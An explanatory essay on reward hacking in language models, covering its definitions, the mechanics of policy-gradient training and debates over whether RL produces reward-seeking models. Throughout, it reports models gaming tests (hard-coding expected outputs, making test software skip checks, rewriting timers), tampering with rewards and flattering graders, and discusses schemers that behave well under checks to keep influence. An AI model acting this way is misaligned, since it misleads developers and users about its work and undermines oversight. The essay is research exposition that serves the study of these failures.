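# Reward hacking in language models: a learned behaviour, not literal reward maximisation

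## What reward is, and the two things people call reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on some measure in a way the measure's designer did not want. Examples include a coding model that edits the tests until they pass and a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings in training. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a family of training methods in which a program acts, gets a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers used the term "reward hacking" for game-playing agents and simulated robots years before they applied it to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The term now has two meanings. Some people use it when a model exploits the scores used to train it, while others use it for cheating on a task, however the model was trained. The two often occur together,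 but either can occur alone.

### Where a reward exists

Developers train a language model in several stages, and only some of these involve a reward.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes an error, called the loss. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, to make that token more probable. The loss measures only how well the model predicts existing text, because at this stage the model doesn't write answers of its own that could be graded.

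Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the same arithmetic on a much smaller set of chosen texts, usually requests paired with good answers. People write some of these texts, and other models write many. For example, the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT learned from answers written by two earlier reasoning models (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*). If the example texts contain cheating, a model can learn that too, even though SFT doesn't score the model's outputs.

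In RL, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The score is the reward. Suppose the model writes eight answers to one problem, and three score 1 and five score 0. The training program changes the weights to make the three answers that scored 1, and answers like them, more probable, and the other five less probable. If one of the three scored 1 by using a trick, the trick becomes more probable too.

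For chat assistants, the reward is usually based on human opinion. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then grades many answers that no person reads. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but trains the language model directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair, without a separate grader to score new outputs.

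A computer can grade mathematics and programming tasks by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code returns what it should. Developers call this RL with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model is given a partly finished code repository and told to make all the unit tests pass. It alternates between writing out its reasoning and viewing or editing files. Some training setups combine several graders. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) uses "reward" to mean the joint output of an automatic verifier, a reward model and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and notes that each can fail in a different way.

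The training program computes the reward after the model has finished writing and uses it to work out how to change the weights. Developers see the reward in their logs, but the model ordinarily does not read it. The model may read text about the grading, such as an instruction that the tests must pass, the error messages from a failed test, or sometimes the scoring code itself. It can infer a good deal from this text, but the text is part of the prompt and has no direct effect on the weights. There is no reward after training ends. If a company tests the finished model and gives it 74 out of 100, that score does not change the model.

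### How the term grew

The usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists reward hacking among five practical research problems. It defines reward hacking as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective function but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In its running example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot may shut its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make more messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleanliness, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

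All of these robots find an unintended way to earn a reward that works exactly as written. The same 2016 paper also covers interference with the reward itself. Its chapter on reward hacking opens with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a programming fault that lets data spill into memory it should not reach, in the code of its own reward function and uses it to obtain an extremely high score. Amodei and colleagues also observe that every reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with enough reach could alter that machinery and award itself points "by fiat". They call this wireheading, the older name for what most researchers now call reward tampering, and they present reward hacking as a generalisation of it. Their definition did not require RL. One of their real examples came from a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds designs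 by selection, which was meant to produce a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

The best-known real case came in December 2016, when *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, described an RL agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

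That game wasn't broken, and the agent didn't alter it. The agent also had no idea that it was doing anything odd. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. Current language models can usually describe what their designers intended, so ignorance explains much less of their behaviour.

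Other names came into use. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used the term "reward gaming" and built small test worlds with two separate measures: a reward that the agent learned from and a performance function that it never saw. This makes the problem measurable, because a designer can watch the reward rise while the hidden performance falls. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in their title, which they defined as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

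Clark and Amodei had suggested human feedback as one remedy for the boat. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent can game human feedback too, with a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. They treated reward tampering as a further challenge, relevant once an agent can affect the computer that stores its reward or the people whose preferences define it. They also conceded that no objective line separates gaming from ingenuity. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised experts with Move 37, and the surprise was welcome only because its designers wanted it to win at Go.

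Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, turned the idea into mathematics. Call the reward used in training the proxy, R̃, and the reward that captures what the designer wants the true reward, R. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that a policy π (a way of behaving) can expect when R does the scoring. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return:

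J_R̃(π′) > J_R̃(π) implies J_R(π′) ≥ J_R(π), for all the policies π and π′ under consideration.

The proxy is hackable if even one pair of policies breaks the rule. In CoastRunners, racing and circling in the lagoon are such a pair, because switching from the first to the second raises the score and lowers the chance of finishing. The rule is strict, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that most reward functions in real use are hackable to some degree. The formula describes two reward functions, so it doesn't show whether any particular model has found the loophole.

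Current surveys keep the broad usage. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as one thing and sorts cases by where the fault lies. Designers have to change the reward if it is flawed, as with the boat, or fix the environment if the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint. The survey describes this boundary as fuzzy, since reward and environment together make up the task. The sorting is useful to engineers, but it does not help much when a finished language model is caught cheating on a test, because nobody outside the company knows what the training rewards were.

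### The split between training and task

Ariana Azarbal argues in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, that "reward hacking" covers two phenomena that need separate names.

Misspecified-reward exploitation happens during RL, when a model earns high reward through a strategy that the developers would have preferred their reward function not to favour. Azarbal describes this as a property of a triple (M, R, R′), where M is the model at some point in its training, R is the reward that trained it and R′ is the reward the developers had in mind. Nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because two models might behave identically even though only one of them learned the behaviour by being rewarded for it.

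Task gaming is cheating on a task that somebody has given the model in words. The model exploits a measure it knows about, such as a set of test cases, and violates the user's intention. An observer can often recognise this from a transcript without knowing anything about the training. Task gaming need not involve code. In one of Azarbal's examples, the prompt asks for a haiku to be judged on its syllables and its number of nature words, and the reply begins with the word "tree" five times.

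Misspecified-reward exploitation can occur without task gaming. Suppose a reward model scores the word "genuinely" more highly than its developers intended. RL against that reward model will produce a chatbot that says "genuinely" too often. The reward encouraged behaviour the developers did not want, but the chatbot has no test to cheat on when it uses the word with a customer. Azarbal puts sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, in the same group when it comes from a reward model that scores it highly.

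Task gaming can also arise without a faulty reward. Azarbal reported an experiment in which training on perfectly labelled outcomes still made a model more likely to hack, even on new problems of the same kind. Training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can have a similar effect. More speculatively, RL with sound rewards may teach a model to persist until it succeeds, which may lead it to cheat when a task is impossible.

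Both kinds of reward hacking occurred in OpenAI's coding experiment, where a reasoning model cheated on the task in its prompt and was rewarded for it in training. The model found ways to subvert the unit tests. In one instance, it planned a short function that would make the testing software skip every test. Two such tricks spread to nearly all the training environments before staff noticed them and patched the faults that allowed them.

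The distinction helps developers choose a fix. If a faulty reward caused the cheating, they can repair the reward or close the loophole. But cheating with another cause may involve no loophole, so Azarbal suggests working on the model's dispositions instead, for example by making it more willing to admit defeat. Azarbal finds it unhelpfully broad to count every unwanted behaviour as exploiting a reward on the grounds that every training process, including pretraining and SFT, has an implicit one. That seems right, because a term that covers every unwanted behaviour doesn't help explain any particular one.

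### How the main organisations use the phrase

Published definitions fall on different sides of this line, and it is often not obvious from the wording which side a definition is on. OpenAI ties reward hacking to RL, as does the US standards institute, NIST, in background notes from late 2025 on cheating in AI evaluations. METR uses the phrase for cheating in general. Anthropic's researchers have used it in more than one way. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean cheating on tasks, learned in RL, while a post on Anthropic's alignment blog extends it to exploiting quirks in a reward model.

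| Who | What counts as reward hacking | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Agents in RL earn high reward through behaviour their designers did not intend | Misspecified-reward exploitation |
| Qi and colleagues, Anthropic | Models in RL learn to "cheat" when they should complete the task as intended | Both together |
| Anthropic's alignment blog | A model exploits biases in a reward model | Misspecified-reward exploitation |
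| METR, 2025 | Any way in which models "cheat" on tasks | Task gaming |
| NIST, 2025 | Models in RL settle on unintended solutions that bring high reward | Misspecified-reward exploitation |

NIST's terminology is the most careful of these. Its staff use a separate term, "evaluation cheating", for behaviour in tests of finished models. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. They include "grader gaming", such as commenting out the checks in a unit test, and "solution contamination", such as finding a published walkthrough of a security puzzle online. The definition depends on the evaluator's intention. NIST deliberately leaves aside whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that its solution was unwelcome, so a model that innocently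 looks up an answer still counts. That suits an institute concerned with valid measurements, but it makes a NIST count of cheating weak evidence about a model's character. Even NIST is not fully consistent, as the same notes describe developers' work to reduce "reward hacking in released models".

METR acknowledges in a footnote that it uses "reward hacking" loosely, since the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over to similar-looking tests. Azarbal, replying to a reader who had quoted the footnote, called this plausible but said METR's results don't establish it, since misdirected persistence could produce the same transcripts. The objection is fair, and METR's own classification of cases shows how much the assumption can matter. On one programming task,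 the agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something that reward hacking in training might have instilled, though it admitted that it was unclear whether this was really cheating.

Researchers who study released models have started to distinguish the two meanings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that "reward hacking" sometimes means only exploitation during RL and sometimes any exploitation of an evaluation function, and they call their subject "deployment-time specification gaming". This covers actions that score highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead applies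 "reward hacking" wherever a model does well on a stand-in measure by an unwanted strategy, with or without RL.

### Claims about motive

None of these definitions requires a model to want reward. The boat agent had no concept of a score-keeper, and a chatbot can overuse "genuinely" without thinking about the reward model that trained it to. The claim that a model wants reward needs separate evidence.

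A reward-seeking model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If such a model believed that the grader favoured short answers, it would write shorter ones, even if it believed that the user preferred long ones. Qi and colleagues use a narrower label, "reward-on-the-episode seeker", for a model that takes harmful actions to score well on the task in front of it but behaves well where no grader is apparent. They apply it to a model they deliberately trained on hackable tasks, and they found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. Azarbal, by contrast, knew of no observed reward-seekers when writing the LessWrong post.

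Literal reward maximisation is the stronger claim that a model chooses reward for its own sake. Such a model would reliably choose a high score with the task left undone over a finished task with no score. Reward tampering, which is easily confused with this, is the act of altering whatever computes or stores the reward. A model might tamper because it values the reward itself, or because rewriting the scoring file was the quickest way to get a difficult task marked as successful.

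Azarbal grants that the distinction between the two kinds of reward hacking becomes less clear for a reward-seeker. Such a model treats high training reward as a task it has worked out for itself, and it can then cheat at that task, for instance by flattering a grader that it expects to favour flattery. A commenter on the post argued that if the task doesn't have to be stated in the prompt, any fully aware AI that hacks its reward is gaming a task. Azarbal replied that this is true only of reward-seekers, and that building it into the terminology would assume what researchers need to find out.

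A model's motive is hard to infer from its behaviour, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that writes the expected test outputs straight into its code may be repeating a habit that training strengthened. It may have interpreted the user's request as a request to pass the tests, or it may be acting on a belief about what the grader checks. It may even be aiming for the reward itself.

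## What a reward does to a model, in theory

Each RL training step uses the text of an answer and the grader's score, but not the reasons behind the answer. A reward therefore strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring text, which helps to explain why a model's motives are so hard to infer.

### The update, step by step

Most RL on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which work directly on the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. At each step, once the grader has scored the model's answers, the training program computes every answer's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average the model can expect on that prompt. It then changes the weights so as to raise the log-probability of the answers that beat the average and lower it for those that fell short. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in RL, gives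 the rule in this form:

∇J ∝ average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

J is the model's expected reward, x is the prompt, y is an answer, A is the advantage, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

In the earlier case of eight answers, three score 1 and five score 0. The average is 0.375, so the three have an advantage of +0.625 and the five have −0.375. If all eight had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the step would change nothing, even if all eight answers were cheats. Training methods calculate the advantage in different ways. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes how the widely used method GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, while RLOO compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Both methods make answers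 that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single score at the end affects the probability of every token in the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the update as a sum over tokens, with each term multiplied by the reward minus a baseline. This doesn't separate the tokens that earned the reward from the rest. If a model writes in its reasoning that the tests check only three inputs, and then hard-codes those three outputs, a reward above the baseline makes both the remark and the code more likely.

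The reward enters the formula only through the multiplier A, so the model doesn't need to see it. If an engineer copied the same advantages from a spreadsheet instead of running a grader, the weights would change in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding model has only two strategies. It can hard-code the expected test outputs, which always passes and earns a reward of 1, or it can write a real solution, which passes 30 percent of the time and so earns 0.3 on average. Let p be the probability that it hard-codes, starting at 5 percent.

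*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact update for this kind of model. A softmax policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each option, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. At each step, an option's logit changes by the product of the learning rate, the option's current probability, and its reward minus the average reward.

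The average reward here is p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.7p. Hard-coding beats that average by 0.7(1 − p), and the real solution falls short of it by 0.7p. The logits therefore change as follows:

hard-coding: + a · p · 0.7(1 − p)

real solution: − a · (1 − p) · 0.7p

These changes are equal and opposite. The log-odds of hard-coding, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the first logit minus the second, so in each step they rise by

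2a · p(1 − p) · 0.7.

With a = 1, the first step adds 0.0665 to the log-odds and takes p from 5 percent to about 5.3 percent. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Step | Hard-codes | Passes the tests | Passes with a real solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 33.5% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 38.3% | 26.5% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 73.6% | 11.3% |
| 30 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 1.4% |

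The model reaches 94.8 percent after 35 steps and passes 95 percent after 36. The change is slow at first because p(1 − p) is small when cheating is rare, and fastest when the two strategies are equally common. A developer watching only the pass rate would think the training run was very successful.

This model consists of two logits and has no representation of reward, a test, a grader or a score. It still ends up cheating 19 times out of 20, so frequent cheating after RL is not in itself evidence that a model wants reward.

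How quickly hard-coding takes over depends heavily on how often real solutions pass. If they passed 90 percent of the time, the factor of 0.7 would shrink to 0.1 and the same increase would take about 250 steps. If they always passed, the reward would not favour cheating. The pressure to cheat is strongest on tasks that the model usually fails. The starting rate also matters. A model that began by hard-coding 0.5 percent of the time would need about 170 steps to reach 95 percent, and one that began at 0.1 percent would need about 740.

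Adding more options can further delay learning the one with the highest reward. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the worst option starts with a probability of 94 percent. If the best option starts at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, the policy converges on the best quickly. If those two probabilities are swapped, the second-best option initially gets a push more than four times as large as the best option's. If the best option is a cheat and the second-best is honest work, a model that starts out trying the honest work more often can improve for a long time before the cheat becomes much more likely.

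### What the example leaves out

The worked example uses exact gradients, which average over everything the model might write. Real training averages only over the answers the model did write, so it can miss rare cheats. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a softmax gives every permitted answer some probability, but many answers are so improbable that a finite sample will practically never contain them. The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is its probability. In a run with 25,600 sampled answers, a trick that the model produces once in 10,000 answers has a 92 percent chance of turning up, while a trick with a probability of one in a million has a chance of about 2.5 percent. If a trick doesn't turn up, it gets no score that the training program could use to reinforce it.

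Wu and colleagues also compared RL-trained models with their starting models to measure how far RL takes a model beyond what it could already do, allowing thousands of attempts per question in most tests. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, at most 2 percent of the questions the trained model solved were ones its starting model could not. On a hard graph-colouring task, one trained model answered 96 percent of questions correctly on the first attempt, against 12 percent for its starting model, yet both reached 100 percent when allowed 2,048 attempts. RL mostly made existing behaviour much more frequent, and only occasionally produced something the starting model never did. These results concern correct solutions, not cheats, but the mechanism is the same.

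A cheat that the model has never sampled can still become more likely indirectly. The two-option model has a separate logit for each strategy, but in a language model the same weights produce every answer. Reinforcing one cheat can therefore make a related cheat more probable, until the model samples that one too and is rewarded for it directly.

For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 real RL runs on programming problems, using small Qwen3 models and two loopholes, and recorded when at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always make this happen sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. The example's figure of 35 steps therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast for a real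 model.

To address this, Deng and colleagues built a richer simulation of the same kind. It tracks the probability that each prompt will lead to a correct answer, a hack or something else, and uses a few real runs to estimate how outcomes on one prompt affect the others. Using ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted when hacking would typically begin in unseen recipes for the larger model, with an error of 11.3 percent. The simulation contains no goals or beliefs, so these predictions required no assumption about why the model hacked.

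### When a reward can be hacked, and when training hacks it

Over the 36 steps of the worked example, the reward almost tripled while real solutions nearly disappeared. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The change from the starting policy to the final one in this example meets that definition.

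Their example of a cleaning robot shows how easily this happens. A household values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the household. If the robot earns a point for the attic alone, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the household would prefer. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the household, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The robot then scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

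Skalse and colleagues prove that no safe proxy of this sort exists once the robot can mix its behaviour freely. If the possible policies include an open set, meaning a region with room to move in every direction, then any unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank those policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, they increase in different directions, so some small change of policy always raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of the two measures' gradients, whose relation at each point determines whether the measures can rank policies differently.

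The theorem covers finite environments. A reward counts as hackable even if no training run would reach either of the two policies that make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Motive is not part of the definition, so two models that assign the same probabilities to actions are the same policy, whatever goes on inside them. The return also weights each situation by how often the policy encounters it, so two models that behave differently only in situations that never come up in training have the same training return.

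Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take the next step and ask when training actually moves towards hacks. They study a verifier, or automatic checker, that accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones, and they call the accepted wrong answers hacks. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in weight space that makes the group more likely, with G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

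(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so an increase in that share can lead to further increases. The hacked share shrinks if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias.

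If a model could choose directly between a correct answer, a hack and a failure, with a separate logit for each, the condition would reduce to q > ½, so hacks would spread only if they already made up most of the accepted answers. In the worked example, however, the model can only choose to try for a correct answer, and trying fails 70 percent of the time, so the weight change that favours correct answers favours failed ones equally. The first term is then zero and the hacked share always grows. With these values, Moya and colleagues' equation gives the same rate of increase as before, 1.4 · p(1 − p) per step at a = 1.

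They also prove that the record of a training run cannot by itself show whether the verifier accepted only correct answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, verifier and starting model. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so the answers, scores and weight changes follow the same pattern, and no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds. Developers need outside information, such as audits that establish whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

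An auditor can run hidden tests to find out whether a model's code works, but has no equally direct way to find out whether the model wrote it out of habit or to please the grader.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner used this mechanism to argue that a trained agent does not, in general, optimise reward. By optimising reward he meant literally maximising it, and he focused on policy-gradient methods. He made three separable claims.

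Maximising expected reward describes what the training algorithm does to the weights. Whether the resulting model wants reward is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because textbooks often introduce RL as learning to maximise a numerical signal. The worked example settles this point in Turner's favour, since the algorithm there adjusts the weights towards higher reward and produces a model with no aims at all.

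Turner also proposed treating a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, which builds up some patterns of thought and weakens others. He denied that it normally expresses a goal, though many practitioners read it as a statement of how good each outcome is. On Turner's view, developers should ask what each reward will strengthen in the model they have, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

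Finally, he predicts that deep RL will not produce agents that primarily value reward for its own sake. His main argument is based on credit assignment, the part of training that determines which computations led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins as it does this, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the reward. It could seize the button, but nothing in its history has reinforced seizing buttons, and its existing drives all concern rubbish. A robot that understood its situation might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

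One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that pursue reward. Turner replied that, by the same argument, people should go through life trying to maximise inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on), because evolution selected for it. People don't do this. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects.

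Convergence proofs don't support the objection either. Mei and colleagues prove that their exact update eventually converges to the option with the highest reward, but their proof requires every option to have a positive probability and the update to take all of them into account. Turner argued that such theorems don't describe real agents, which don't explore everything. An agent that never presses the button receives no reinforcement for pressing it, just as a person can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

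He allowed that reward-seeking was possible. Some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expected intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary desires related to reward. He also said he had not analysed what would change if developers started with a pretrained language model.

That was the weak point, and in December 2025 he withdrew one of his arguments because of it. He had argued that a desire for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in RL, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. This may be true of a robot that starts with no knowledge, or of a child who comes to love friends and games long before learning about dopamine. But a language model has read about reward, RL and reward hacking before its first RL step. It can produce thoughts about reward from the start, and if those thoughts precede a high-scoring answer, the update strengthens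 them like any other tokens.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He gives two reasons besides the models' early knowledge of the concept. Models may have learned from their training data that clever AIs chase reward, and may come to act out that stereotype. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He stands by his points about definitions and goals, and still expects ordinary RL not to produce a literal reward maximiser spontaneously. He has turned that forecast into testable predictions.

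His restatement also separates his thesis from the cheating that people had begun to cite against it. A model that hard-codes test outputs has found an unintended solution, which is consistent with the 2022 argument. The worked example supports him, because a thoroughly successful cheat emerged in it without any desire for reward. Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose that a model has to make a program faster and rewrites the timer so that it always shows zero. The timer can be seen as part of the task, which makes this an unintended solution, or as part of the machinery that computes the reward, which makes it tampering. The thesis is also narrow, since an agent can fall well short of literal reward maximisation and still base much of what it does on its beliefs about the grader.

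### The case for expecting reward-seeking

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) accepts Turner's starting point that RL makes highly rewarded actions more likely, and that this leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. The claim that training will produce a reward-seeker therefore needs its own argument, but Carlsmith thinks it natural to give that hypothesis special weight.

One of his reasons is that goals close to reward lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model with situational awareness, meaning one that knows it is in training and what the training will reward. His other reason is that training can weaken the alternatives. If a model is driven by curiosity, for example, developers can construct situations in which following its curiosity earns a low score, and training will then weaken the drive. They can do the same for any goal that is easy to separate from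 reward. Such situations don't weaken a goal of scoring well, because a model with that goal does whatever earns the score in each of them.

The second reason partly answers Turner's example of the red object. If the goal is always red, training can't distinguish between wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things, but developers can separate the two by painting the goal blue. As training becomes more varied, fewer substitute goals stay correlated with the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes a similar argument about scale, calling reward-seeking a natural attractor because tracking the grader works under almost any reward function.

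Carlsmith compares models that deliberately aim for a good score, which he calls training-gamers, to engineers who work for good performance reviews. Some might value the reviews themselves, and others might want the pay rise that follows. He contrasts them with models that pursue the rewarded thing directly, such as a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and wants gold coins. He calls these models training saints, but the name can mislead when the reward is flawed. If passing the tests earns the reward, a model that wants the tests to pass by any means seems to meet his description. Other models pursue a different goal that happened to go along with high reward.

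In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into one framework. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads to that pattern being selected. To predict which patterns will gain influence, they draw a causal diagram from the model's actions, through the reward, to influence over the finished model's behaviour.

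Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong. A model motivated only to pass the correct tests misses reward it could get by passing the wrong ones too and by raising its score from the reward model. The motives the developers intended are therefore at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed.

Models with very different motives can get the maximum reward. A reward-seeker does because it wants reward, and reward leads to selection. A schemer does if it wants something in the distant future and behaves as training rewards in order to keep its influence until then. What Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge also does. It is a patchwork of drives that together produce the most highly rewarded behaviour: pass the correct tests, pass the wrong tests when there are any, and write in the style that the reward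 model scores highly. A kludge can include habits with no goal behind them.

Mallen and Shlegeris see one main reason to doubt that RL will produce a patchwork of habits. In a new training environment, the model has no ready-made habit to follow, but it may well know which actions would score highly. RL then strengthens the general motive that produced those actions. They compare this to pretraining, in which a model could memorise each text but mostly learns general patterns, because a pattern that helps with many texts receives many more updates.

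The best argument for reward-seeking is stronger when training is more varied. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward function. A model could then earn the maximum reward with a separate motive for each kind, and a general motive to seek reward would have few chances to earn more.

They also list influences other than reward and compare them to a Bayesian prior, the starting estimate that evidence then revises. A single general motive may need fewer weights to store than many special ones, which favours reward-seeking. Habits are quicker to execute than reasoning about the grader, which favours the patchwork. Present-day models also remain close to their pretrained behaviour in many respects, and often finish RL without ever having tried hacks that would have earned reward.

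Developers also apply selection pressure when they examine a model before releasing it. They might offer it a credible reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then change the training. With these checks included, reward-seeking may no longer be the motive that selection most favours. A schemer that wanted to be released would have more reason to refuse, so the same checks could favour scheming, which is worse.

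Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that if each training step depends heavily on what the model has already become, the final result may have little to do with which motive is fittest. For example, a model that loses reward for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, adds that the original left out the effect of a model's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. The framework shows that reward-seeking is one of several motives that fit the incentives and gives conditions under which it becomes more likely, but it doesn't show that any existing model has this motive.

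### One score, three dispositions

Suppose a language model is trained with RL on programming tasks with weak tests, and by the end it hard-codes the answers almost every time. It could have learned at least three things.

A model that writes expected test outputs into its code may have a narrow habit of doing so when a coding task has visible tests. It may instead have a general tendency to cheat, and look for the easiest way to satisfy any check it can find. Or it may be reward-seeking, and hard-code the outputs because it believes the grader will give them a high score. All three dispositions produce the same code on the training tasks and receive the same score, so the scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

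The dispositions come apart elsewhere:

| Disposition | Training tasks with weak tests | A new kind of task with a weak check | A coding task whose grader, the model believes, rewards admitting failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow habit | Hard-codes | Does the task normally | Hard-codes |
| General tendency to cheat | Hard-codes | Exploits the check | Still tries to get past the tests |
| Reward-seeking | Hard-codes | Exploits the check if it expects that to score well | Admits failure |

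These are idealised cases, and a real model may well be a mixture of them. Training can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a well-meaning model that gets a low score for refusing to hard-code an answer to a faulty test. The update might make it want to hard-code, or make it believe that the developers had wanted hard-coding all along. In the second case, convincing it otherwise should be enough to stop the cheating.

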